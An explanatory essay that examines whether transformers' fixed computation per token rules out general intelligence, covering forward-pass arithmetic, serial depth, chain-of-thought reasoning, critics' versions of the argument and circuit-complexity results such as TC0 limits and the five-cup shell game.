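# Does fixed computation per output rule out general intelligence in transformer language models?

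## What does a transformer compute each time it produces a token?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such networks. The network reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it runs through the same fixed number of layers of calculations.

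Some writers conclude from this that a transformer cannot be generally intelligent, whatever its size. They argue that general intelligence requires the ability to follow a train of thought for as long as a problem takes, and that a system with a limit on its computation per output lacks that ability. This is the fixed-time argument. The usual replies are that a model can write out its steps and continue from them, that people have limits too, and that engineers can change the architecture. Whether any of these replies works depends a good deal on which quantity is limited, because "fixed time" can refer to quantities that behave quite differently.

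### From text to a probability for every token

GPT-3 is an old model, but it is a convenient example because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives its dimensions. The model has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) arranged in 96 layers.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token. Wolfram's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* explains that the network first replaces each token with a list of 12,288 numbers, called its embedding, and adds to it a second list of the same length that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The result is five lists, one for each token.

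The lists then pass through the layers, each of which has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step moves information between positions. It computes three new lists from each list, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds in the values in proportion to those weights. This way, the list for "is" can pick up information about France and capitals. The feed-forward step then works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix that expands it to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix that reduces it to 12,288 numbers again.

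At the top, the network converts the list at the last position into about 50,000 numbers, one probability for each token in its vocabulary. "Paris" should get most of the total. One run from input to probabilities is a forward pass. A step outside the network, which takes little compute, then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw that favours the probable ones. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the result. Researchers call this repetition the autoregressive loop, and Wolfram describes it as an "outer loop". It is the only loop, because within a pass numbers only move up through the layers.

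### Work, depth and seconds

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. If each addition takes one unit of time, one person needs seven units. Four people need only three, because they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the four sums in pairs, then add the last two. A hundred people would also need three, because each round of additions uses the sums from the round before.

Computer scientists distinguish between work and depth. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines work as the total number of operations, here seven, and depth as the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence, here three. Depth sets a lower bound on running time. Elapsed time also depends on the chips and how well the engineers use them, so a company can halve it without altering the model. Despite its name, the fixed-time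 argument therefore concerns work and, above all, serial depth, rather than seconds.

The work is easy to calculate for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues count one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which gives roughly 350 billion operations. (Wolfram's figure is 175 billion, because he counts one calculation per weight.) Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, show where the parameters sit. If d is the length of the lists, each layer has about 4d² parameters in its attention step and 8d² in its feed-forward step. For GPT-3 that makes 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion, which is nearly the whole model. Their estimate for the cost of a forward pass, per token, is

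operations ≈ 2N + 2 × L × n × d

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers and n the number of tokens in the context.

The amount of computation in this formula does not depend on what the text is about. Completing "The capital of France is" takes as much computation as a pass over an equally long text that ends by asking for the product of two nine-digit numbers. If the product takes more steps than the layers supply, the pass still ends after the last layer, and the probability spreads over many plausible-looking digits. Newer designs such as mixture-of-experts models change the amount of computation per token, but it still does not depend on the content. In these models, each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks, called "experts". *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives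 an example with 64 experts per layer, of which each token uses eight, so about 11 billion of the model's 91 billion parameters are active at a time. The token affects which experts are used, but the number is always eight. Only designs that loop internally can spend more rounds on a harder token, and the standard transformer does not loop.

Depth is harder to measure because it depends on what counts as a step. Counting layers gives 96 for GPT-3. Wolfram counts smaller steps and finds about 400 along the longest path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object to counting layers because it is unclear, for example, whether a normalisation operation is a layer of its own. They instead use a measure from the theory of circuits, the longest chain of elementary operations on at most two numbers each. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with about 27 billion parameters, they get at most 11,662 steps at its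 maximum text length.

By the two-operations rule, a forward pass through that model takes at least 54 billion operations per token. It does them in a chain of only 11,662 steps, so each step averages more than four million operations in parallel.

These depth figures are upper bounds, since a shallower arrangement might compute the same function, and they vary with the method. The same team calculated 11,662 by hand for one model, and their automatic calculator gives 14,856 for it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a bound of 21,235 for the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B on a text of 256,000 tokens, but I would not conclude much from comparing it with the other figures.

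 Bounds of this kind are comparable only where the same method produced both.

### How fixed is "fixed"?

Growth notation describes how the number of steps in a computation rises with the size n of its input, ignoring constant factors. When n doubles, an O(n) step count doubles and an O(n²) step count roughly quadruples. For example, if everyone at a party shakes hands with everyone else, twenty guests make 190 handshakes and forty make 780. An O(log n) step count rises by the same small amount each time n doubles, and an O(1) step count does not rise.

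The number of layers in a pass is constant, or O(1), regardless of the text's length. GPT-3 has 96. But the model compares each new token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, so the second term in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues grows in proportion to the context. Over a text of n tokens, these comparisons add up to O(n²). *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that this is why practical models have a context window, a preset maximum number of tokens that they can take into account at once. GPT-3's window is 2,048 tokens.

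When the window is full, the second term is about 4.8 billion operations, a little over one per cent of the 350 billion. The true figure is somewhat lower because every other layer in GPT-3 restricts attention to nearby tokens. In a model of GPT-3's shape with a much longer window, the two terms would be equal at 12 × 12,288, or about 147,000 tokens, and beyond that attention would account for most of the operations. The work per token therefore has an upper limit only because the context window is limited in length.

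On the stricter measure, even depth grows slowly with the length of the text. Attention adds up contributions from all T tokens in view, and adding T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. The bound on depth for Gemma 3 27B is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, so doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to a chain of more than 11,000. "Constant depth" is therefore a fair description but not an exact one.

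### Why stored keys and values do not lengthen the chain

A program that runs a transformer does not recompute everything for each new token. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so new tokens don't change the keys and values already computed, and the program stores them for reuse. Reusing these results does not by itself allow more sequential steps as the text gets longer, because each layer's keys and values are computed from the output of the layer below, and the number of layers is fixed.

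Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, argued that a model can spend only a fixed number of compute cycles on each prediction. When a commenter pointed out that later positions draw on the internal results of earlier ones, Wyeth inferred that models could consider a sequence in greater depth as it grew. A second commenter then traced the computation layer by layer, and Wyeth withdrew the inference.

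If three successive tokens are A, B and C, we can write A0 for the list above A before the first layer, A1 for the list after that layer, and so on. The network computes C2 from A1, B1 and C1. It cannot use A2 or B2, because the second layer's keys and values come from the first layer's output. Information therefore moves up a layer each time it passes to a later token. A chain of computation can run from A0 to B1 to C2, but that uses two layers, and in a 96-layer network a chain reaches the top after 96 steps, however many tokens there are. A later position has more stored results to draw on, but no more layers in which to build on them.

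Older recurrent networks differ because each layer carries a state from one token to the next, so a chain of sequential steps can run the length of the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, counts it as an advantage that an attention layer needs only a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs O(n) for a text of n tokens. All the positions in a training text can therefore go through the transformer at the same time.

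### What changes when the model reads its own output

Unlike a stored key, a token produced at the top of the network goes back in at the bottom and passes through all 96 layers again. A chain of computation can therefore run through the full stack once for each token written, so after many tokens its greatest possible length is about the number of layers times the number of tokens. The figures below are for GPT-3 and leave out the small attention term.

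| Task | Total work | Longest chain, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Produce one token | 350 billion operations | 96 |
| Read a 1,000-token prompt in one pass | 350 trillion | 96 |
| Write 1,000 tokens | 350 trillion | 96,000 |

Reading a thousand tokens takes the same amount of arithmetic as writing a thousand, but writing them requires a chain of sequential steps a thousand times longer. Writing also takes more time, because the chips can process a prompt all at once but must finish each written token before starting the next. Besta and colleagues identify this sequential decoding as the bottleneck in the running time of the model being trained.

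However, each token carries little information from the top of the network back to the first layer. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries less than 16 bits, while the list at the top of the network holds 12,288 numbers. Later passes can still use the stored keys and values, but a result must be written into the text before the network can process it again from the first layer.

Writers on AI safety often count serial depth differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restart the count of "opaque" serial depth at every token a person can read, because they are concerned with reasoning that nobody can inspect. By that count, a standard transformer's depth is proportional to its number of layers, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also states. This is compatible with the table, which continues the count across written tokens.

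A chain of thought is text that a model writes on the way to an answer and can read back. Asked for 47 × 36, a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the sum is 1,692. Later passes can use the results already written. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes two ways to elicit a chain of thought, which are to show the model worked examples or to add "Let's think step by step" before the answer. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Besta and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi k1.5 as examples. In a common form of this training, an automatic check rewards the model when its final answer matches the known solution or its code passes the tests.

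The usual model of computation without a preset limit is the Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing each 1 to 0 until it meets a 0, which it changes to 1 before halting. It makes three changes to turn 1011 into 1100, and a million and one changes if the number ends in a million 1s. The rules are the same in both cases, but the length of the run depends on the input. Such a machine is unbounded because its rules set no limit in advance on the number of steps, even though every run that halts is finite.

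A single forward pass performs a fixed amount of computation, whereas a Turing machine can run for any number of steps. Generating tokens in a loop comes closer, since a program can keep appending them for as long as its operator pays. But a Turing machine's tape is unlimited, while GPT-3's context window holds only 2,048 tokens. Once the text is longer than that, the oldest tokens drop out of the window, along with any intermediate results the model has not copied forward.

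## Why would general intelligence need trains of thought of unbounded length?

The fixed-time argument turns the difference between a forward pass and a Turing machine into a claim about intelligence:

1. A general problem-solver must be able to keep exploring a problem for as long as the problem demands.
2. A transformer's architecture limits how long it can compute before it gives an output.
3. Therefore a transformer is not a general problem-solver.

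An unbounded train of thought is finite, but its length has no limit set in advance, as with a Turing machine's computation. The designers of a network, however, choose the number of steps, T, before they know which problems it will meet. If for every T some solvable problems need more than T steps, the network cannot solve all of them. Doubling the number of layers allows about 2T steps, but some problems need more than 2T. Proponents therefore claim that no increase in size will help.

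If "output" means a single token, the second premise simply describes how the network works. The first premise is a claim about intelligence and needs a defence.

### Why hard problems seem to need search

Some problems take more steps just because they are longer. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, point out that adding two two-digit numbers takes three one-digit additions, counting the carry, while adding two four-digit numbers may take seven. By the same count, adding two n-digit numbers takes up to 2n − 1 one-digit additions, and n has no maximum.

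Other problems call for search, which means trying candidates until one passes a test. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gives chess and route-finding as examples in a magazine interview, Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024). A chess player explores a tree of possible moves and replies, which may be small or enormous. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 61 million billion. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need less than a millisecond for ten cities and almost two years for twenty. Faster methods exist, but all the known exact ones can also slow down steeply as the number of cities grows.

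However, freedom to search is not enough to solve every problem. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which could in principle solve any problem stated as a search with a way to check the result. According to LeCun, they did not realise how often such a search is intractable, meaning that it takes more steps than any computer could perform. The first premise is therefore plausible only as the claim that being able to keep searching is necessary for general problem-solving, though often not sufficient.

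Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that learning answers beforehand can replace search only up to a point. It is fairly easy to see what happens to an equation if you differentiate both sides, but much harder to look at a theorem and say at once what the first step of its proof should be. A network that could do that for every theorem would be too complex to learn. Byrnes granted that people store the results of past searches and can retrieve them quickly. But somebody has to do the search first, so a new problem has no stored result to retrieve.

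People also seem to do better when they think for longer. Byrnes's examples are a camouflaged animal that becomes visible after a minute of staring and a mistake in a line of code that becomes visible after a few seconds. A small experiment also suggests this. Blocksworld, a standard test of planning, involves rearranging toy blocks into a given stack, moving one at a time. Mystery Blocksworld renames the actions, so that "pick up" might become "attack", and familiarity with blocks no longer helps. Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), in a set of lecture slides called *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, reports that five people each tried one such puzzle for $10, with a further $15 if they succeeded, and that all five did. GPT-4 solved one of 600. Kambhampati concludes that people are capable of slow, deliberate thought but would rather avoid it unless someone pays them. The experiment shows that people can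 solve these puzzles, but with five participants and no group working without the bonus, it doesn't show how much the extra effort contributed.

### Versions of the argument from 2020 to 2026

Byrnes was among the first to apply this reasoning to transformers, when GPT-3 was new. He guessed that its 96 layers imitate a process in which the brain proposes explanations for what it perceives, lets them compete, and keeps looking if none fits. A person can continue that process by thinking a little longer. Byrnes argued that if a transformer imitates only the first 100 milliseconds or so, it can never continue further, because its number of layers is fixed. He worried more that such a model could not permanently add new concepts to what it knows. He described his confidence as very low, and in 2023 he added a notice telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with all or even most of the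 essay.

Jonathan Marcus (2023) chose a precisely defined problem, applying SHA-1 five hundred times. SHA-1 is a hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of 40 characters. It does so in 80 rounds, each of which uses the result of the one before. Hashing a short text, then hashing the result, and so on 500 times takes 40,000 rounds in sequence, and nobody knows a way to skip any. An ordinary laptop finishes the task almost instantly, but even the 11,662 elementary steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted in a pass through Gemma 3 27B are too few to follow the rounds one by one. The example shows the limit clearly, but a person without a computer would hardly attempt the task, so failing at it is weak evidence of a lack of general intelligence.

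The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport (2024) based his version on mistakes that GPT-4 had made in tests at Microsoft. When asked to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make the total 106, GPT-4 failed to find the answer, which is to replace the 4 with a 6. It also failed to write a sensible poem whose last line was the first line reversed. Newport argued that both tasks require a solver to simulate the future, and that language models can never do this because their architectures are "incapable of recurrence or iteration or on-demand exploration of novel possibilities". The poem is a fair example, since the writer has to plan the last line while writing the first, but the equation is a poor one because it takes only a subtraction and a division. These should fit comfortably into a network of GPT-3's depth, so a shortage of sequential steps is probably not why the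 model failed.

LeCun's emphasis has shifted from fixed computation to search. In the 2024 interview he contrasted language models, which turn an input into an output in a fixed number of computational steps, with reasoning, which "can take a variable number of steps depending on the complexity of the problem". In the 2026 conversation with James Manyika, a Google executive, he argued mainly from search, saying that a pure language model does not search at all. Some systems produce many candidate sequences of tokens and use a second network to rate them, but he calls this "a very primitive form" of search and does not count such systems as pure language models. He thinks the search should take place in an abstract, continuous space and not among tokens. This objection is different from the one about fixed steps, because a system could write a million tokens and still search in a way he considers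 wrong. He remains critical of language models. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that large language models are not the future of AI.

Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, observes in his 2024 slides that a language model takes constant time per token, so it guesses the answer to an undecidable question as quickly as the answer to a trivial one. (A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. One example is whether a given program will ever halt.) He adds that asking the model to "pause" makes no difference. In a column for Communications of the ACM, he had already argued that principled reasoning often involves hard search, and that language models instead retrieve approximate matches from their training. His evidence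 was that GPT-4's results fell sharply when his group renamed the objects and actions in planning problems, a change that doesn't affect an ordinary planning program.

A quick guess at an undecidable question does not show that the guesser is unable to think for longer, so the remark about speed proves less than it seems to. People can guess quickly at such questions too.

By 2025 there were reasoning models, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, solved 256 of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems. Kambhampati and his co-authors accept that this is a clear improvement. But they deny that a model like R1 adapts its computation to the problem, because it produces every token of its reasoning exactly as an ordinary model would, and because even the first ChatGPT gave longer answers to some questions than to others. Both observations are correct, but it is less clear that they support the denial. R1 stops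 when the network predicts an end marker, and that prediction depends on the problem and on the working so far, so the number of passes does vary with the problem. The architecture doesn't guarantee that it varies by the right amount, and Kambhampati and his co-authors complain that R1 produces more than 30 pages of text even for very small and simple problems.

### The same premise and the opposite conclusion

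Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had expected thought to require loops. In a 2023 interview (*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*), he was surprised that deep thinking could come out of language models, where signals travel in only one direction. He took his surprise as a sign of his own naivety, not as proof that the thinking was shallow.

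In 2022, a writer called porby had based an argument on the same surprise. Porby fully accepted the second premise, agreeing that a single run of GPT-3 can carry out only algorithms that finish in constant time, so some whole numbers will always be too large for it to divide in one step, whatever its training. Yet GPT-3 could write working code, and a dialogue in which one character corrects another's mistake about balancing parentheses. Porby concluded that much of what people call intelligence may need far less computation than they had supposed, and that general AI was therefore closer. Porby's median estimate for its arrival was about 2030. Porby also expected models to improve when developers encouraged them to reason in smaller steps, which is roughly what reasoning models do.

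This inference also goes too far in places. A page of code takes hundreds of passes, so GPT-3's success shows that each token needs little computation, but it is much weaker evidence that the whole page does. Training can also store the results of long computations in the weights. A student who has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 can answer without multiplying, but somebody once had to do the multiplication. A fast answer to a familiar question is therefore poor evidence that the question is simple. Porby's argument is stronger for questions unlike anything in the training text, because the model has few stored results to use.

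### Does "output" mean a token or an answer?

In LeCun's 2024 description, a model receives an input and "you get an output" after a fixed number of steps. "Output" could mean the next token or the finished reply, and the second premise is true for only one of these meanings.

If "output" means a token, the second premise holds, because each pass has a fixed depth. But a model that has to apply SHA-1 five hundred times can write down the first hash, read it back, work out the second, and continue until it has written all 500 hashes, or 20,000 characters. If a whole hash is too much for a few passes, it can write out the 80 rounds as well. The premises therefore imply only that a single pass is not a general problem-solver. To reach a conclusion about the model, a proponent would have to add that a problem-solver must complete its exploration before it writes anything down, a condition that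 mathematicians who work on paper do not meet.

If "output" means an answer, it fits the first premise better, since solving a problem depends on how much thinking comes before the solution. But the second premise is then false for a model that writes before it answers, because the architecture does not determine how many tokens come before the answer. The premise is still true of the same model when a user insists on having the answer first. A model that must begin with "yes" or "no" and then explain itself has to choose the word in a single pass, before it has written any reasoning that could help.

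In practice, a train of thought always has some maximum length, because the context window is finite and generating tokens costs money. A proponent could restate the second premise in terms of these limits, but it would then be about memory and money, and developers can provide more of both without adding layers to the model.

The argument looks sound if a reader lets "output" change meaning, from a token in the second premise, where computation is clearly limited, to an answer in the conclusion. This criticism is weaker against what Byrnes wrote in 2020, since he was asking what the layers could do on their own, and the "Let's think step by step" prompt dates from 2022. It is much stronger against Newport, who ruled out iteration of any kind. A reader replied under his post that he had overlooked the autoregressive loop, and that people can already ask ChatGPT to make a plan and then follow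 it.

### Impossible or only impractical?

That reader also suggested giving the model functions for storing notes and deleting the last few tokens, so that it could back out of a bad idea. Another commenter answered that this would be "terribly inefficient", and that developers would do better to combine language models with separate planning programs. This commenter was questioning whether using a language model is a sensible way to explore, rather than whether it can explore at all.

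The strict and practical versions of the fixed-time argument call for different evidence. The strict version holds that a transformer cannot solve some solvable problems, no matter how much time, memory and training it receives. A mathematical proof that a transformer can carry out any computation by writing out the steps would refute this, even if the method were impractically slow. The practical version holds that a transformer could follow a long train of thought in principle, but that doing so takes too many resources or produces too many errors. Testing this version requires measurements, because a proof would only show what is possible.

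Byrnes also made a practical argument in his essay. He noted that a recurrent network can in principle imitate any algorithm, including the tree search that DeepMind's engineers programmed into the game-playing system AlphaZero. But the network would have to use parallel hardware to imitate a serial computer, then use that simulated computer to imitate a parallel algorithm. He guessed that this might be a million times less efficient than running the search directly. He did not rule out attaching a search program to a network.

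The measurements so far are mixed. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, at a cost of $1.80 per hundred problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 587 at $42.12 per hundred, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 582 at $2.07. Longer reasoning came with much better results, but the models also differ in training. The price of o1-preview was about twenty times that of DeepSeek-R1 for nearly the same score, so a high price is a poor guide to how much computation the problems need. The reasoning models still failed on larger problems, and they often gave confident but impossible plans for puzzles that had no solution.

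*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern over a wider range of problems. Models trained to reason at length did better on every task, but the gains shrank as the tasks became more complex. Using more tokens did not in itself indicate a better answer. Models with similar accuracy used very different numbers of tokens, and the same model could use very different amounts when asked the same question twice.

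Shrinking gains would support the practical version if they set in early, on tasks that people do easily. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that, over a considerable range, AI systems use more tokens on bigger tasks, much as people spend more hours on them. Within that range, the AI costs a constant fraction of what a human would. Beyond it, each further improvement takes more and more computation. More capable systems extend the range, so a practical limit measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

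## Which problems are out of reach for a single forward pass?

A model that must answer with its next token has one forward pass to compute the answer. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, answers much of the question of which problems the model can solve in that pass. These results are narrower than popular accounts suggest, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and most of them depend on an unproven conjecture.

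### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists model a forward pass as a Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of logic gates that turns a string of 0s and 1s into an output. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study a family of circuits, one for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

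A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 or, in the other version, if at most k are. Given 110011, an "at most 3" gate outputs 0, because four of the bits are 1. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

Such circuits can solve some problems that seem to need many sequential steps, such as parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A simple program reads the bits in order and flips its answer at every 1, taking one step per bit. A threshold circuit can test every odd number k at once, using one gate for "at least k" and another for "at most k". If both gates output 1 for some k, the string contains exactly k 1s and the answer is yes. For a thousand bits, this takes about 1,500 gates but a depth of only three.

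NC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow in proportion to log n but whose gates each take only two inputs. It includes all of TC0, because a tree of these small gates can do the same counting as a threshold gate. Most theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but they have no proof. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody has even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a power of n) lies outside TC0.

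### Why a forward pass fits into TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if every number inside it has O(log n) bits of precision, where n is the number of tokens. A number with this precision can identify any position in the text (11 bits are enough for the 2,048 positions in GPT-3's window) but cannot store the whole text. Real models use 16 or 32 bits however long the text is, which is a tighter restriction once n is large enough. Some earlier proofs that transformers are Turing-complete assumed infinite precision.

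The proof replaces the network, piece by piece, with a circuit. A string of c log n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a complete lookup table for any function of such a string, with a depth of three. Comparing a query with a key is a function of this kind. So is multiplying a value by its weight, and so is the feed-forward step. The circuit can look up all positions at the same time. Attention also has to add up n numbers, and threshold circuits can do that in some constant depth s. Each layer needs three tables and two sums, and the embedding needs one more table, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

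3 + (9 + 2s) × L

For GPT-3's 96 layers, the formula gives a circuit depth of 867 + 192s. The formula does not include the number of tokens, so a longer text makes the circuit larger but not deeper.

Much of the paper is about uniformity, the further requirement that one program with very little memory can write out the circuit for every n. Without it, someone could build the right answer into each circuit by hand, and the family could "solve" even undecidable problems.

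If the usual conjectures hold, a single pass therefore cannot solve arbitrary systems of linear equations, general planning problems, or the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. But the theorem only concerns exact solutions for all sufficiently large inputs, so a given model may still be able to solve these problems at the sizes people ask about. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that their setup excludes models that read back their own output.

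Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, which leaves little room for long chains of steps. They speculate that every architecture equally suited to parallel training will have similar limits. Merrill and colleagues later found that S4 and Mamba also stay within TC0, although both carry a state from token to token and look recurrent. Some newer recurrent and hybrid designs do not appear to stay within TC0.

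### Five cups and n swaps

In a shell game, a performer shuffles cups by swapping two at a time, and the player has to say where one of them ended up. Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE and the performer makes eight swaps.

| Swap | Places exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | CBADE |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | CBEDA |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | CDEBA |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | DCEBA |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | DCEAB |
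| 6 | 2 and 3 | DECAB |
| 7 | 1 and 5 | BECAD |
| 8 | 2 and 4 | BACED |

This method takes one step per swap, and each step needs the previous result. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes how a transformer could carry it out by applying one swap per layer. A 96-layer network using this method could track only about 96 swaps.

A player can also start in the middle, because a swap moves the same positions whatever the cups are. Together, swaps 3 and 4 rearrange any row into its fourth, first, third, second and fifth cups, so ABCDE becomes DACBE. Working out the effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps, then combining those effects in pairs, gives the following.

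| Round | Combined effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: CBEDA; swaps 3–4: DACBE; swaps 5–6: ACBED; swaps 7–8: EDCBA |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: DCEBA; swaps 5–8: DEBCA |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: BACED |

The first entry of round 2, for example, comes from taking the fourth, first, third, second and fifth letters of CBEDA. Eight swaps need three rounds, a thousand need ten, and a million need twenty. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a table of 120 × 120 entries covers every pair of orders, and each round takes constant depth. For n swaps, the total depth is proportional to log n, which puts the problem in NC1.

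If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that any problem in NC1 can be translated into a question about rearranging five objects, and a constant-depth circuit can do the translation. If a constant-depth threshold circuit could then track five cups through any number of swaps, the two circuits together would solve any NC1 problem in constant depth, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

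Constant depth is enough for three cups. Every rearrangement of three cups is a rotation of the row, with or without one fixed swap, so a circuit can track the cups in two counting stages. It first finds at each point whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, which determines the direction in which later rotations count. It then adds up the rotations. The rearrangements of five cups form a non-solvable group, which means they cannot be broken down into counting stages like these.

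The same problem arises in less artificial settings. Merrill and colleagues found it in a story about people trading coins, Python code that swaps list entries, and chess games whose moves name only the starting and target squares. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the proof to videos of moving objects.

However, this limit is very high. If each layer could carry out one round of the tree method, 96 layers would be enough for 2^96 swaps, or about 80 billion billion billion, which is more than any context window will ever hold. Li and colleagues found that transformers trained on this task learn either the tree method or a variant that first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. They found no evidence of the step-by-step method. Even so, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a transformer's accuracy fell quickly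 as the number of swaps grew, while a recurrent network and a hybrid stayed nearly perfect. A deep enough transformer could do the task, but training does not necessarily produce one that is reliable on long sequences.

### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions (apply one to the result of the other) when the functions have too many possible inputs for the layer's size. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends this result to any fixed number of layers, without assuming that TC0 differs from NC1.

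The task is a chain of lookups. The prompt contains L tables in reverse order, from table L to table 1, then a starting value, and finally a query, which is a list of further values. A solver looks up the starting value in table 1, then looks up the result together with the first item of the query in table 2, and so on to table L. In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind nearly all chatbots, each position draws only on earlier ones. The positions that hold the tables come before the query, so they cannot use it to combine tables in advance, and the final position has to fetch the results one after another.

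Chen and colleagues proved that for this task the width of an L-layer model has to grow as a power of n. With one more layer, the number of parameters needs to grow only as a power of log n, which is far slower. The width requirement for L layers holds even if the feed-forward step can compute any function.

The result does not cover encoders, such as Google's BERT, in which every position attends to every other. An encoder can combine the tables in pairs, much like the swaps, so it needs only about log L layers. A comparable bound for encoders would settle a long-standing open question about threshold circuits, so a proof is probably far off.

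The theorem applies only to prompts far longer than any real model can handle. It requires H × d × p to be at most n^(1/16^L), where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d the length of the list each head works on, p the precision in bits, n the number of tokens in the prompt, and L the number of layers. GPT-3 uses lists of 12,288 numbers, so at 16 bits each, H × d × p is about 197,000. A single layer of that width would meet the condition only with a prompt of more than 10^84 tokens, and two layers would need more than 10^1,355. Real models may well fail on much shorter prompts, but this theorem does not show at what length.

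### Examples that constant depth does not rule out

Constant depth does not explain every mistake in arithmetic. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) claims that models confined to TC0 cannot compute parity, addition or comparison for inputs of arbitrary length, but the parity circuit described earlier is a counterexample. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim about multi-digit addition.

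All the carries in an addition can be found at once, although people learn to add from right to left because each carry seems to depend on the one before. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to at least 10 and every column in between adds up to 9. In 4,758 + 1,246, the columns add up to 14, 9, 9 and 5 from right to left, so the 14 sends a carry all the way to the thousands, and the sum is 6,004. A circuit can check all pairs of columns at the same time, so longer numbers need more one-digit additions but no more depth.

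Matrix multiplication is similar. Each entry of the product is a sum of products, and none of the multiplications depends on another. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes a million multiplications by the ordinary method, but a circuit can do them all at the same time and then add up the results.

Division looks more sequential, since long division produces one digit at a time. But a circuit can divide by y by multiplying by 1/y. After scaling y to lie between ½ and 1, let u = 1 − y. Then

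1/y = 1 + u + u² + u³ + …

Each term is at most half the one before, so about n terms give n binary digits. Merrill and colleagues, citing 2001 work by William Hesse, report that multiplying or adding a whole list of n-bit integers is in TC0, so a threshold circuit can compute all the powers at once and add them in constant depth. So although Porby is right that some whole numbers are too large for GPT-3 to divide in one step, constant depth is not the reason. GPT-3 has a fixed width and limited precision, and its training may never have led it to an algorithm like this one.

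Circuit size also matters. A TC0 circuit may have n³ or n^10 gates, while a pass over n tokens compares only about n² pairs. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, a model can make up the difference with blank tokens, called padding, which add parallel computation but no depth. With enough padding, an idealised transformer can solve every problem in TC0.

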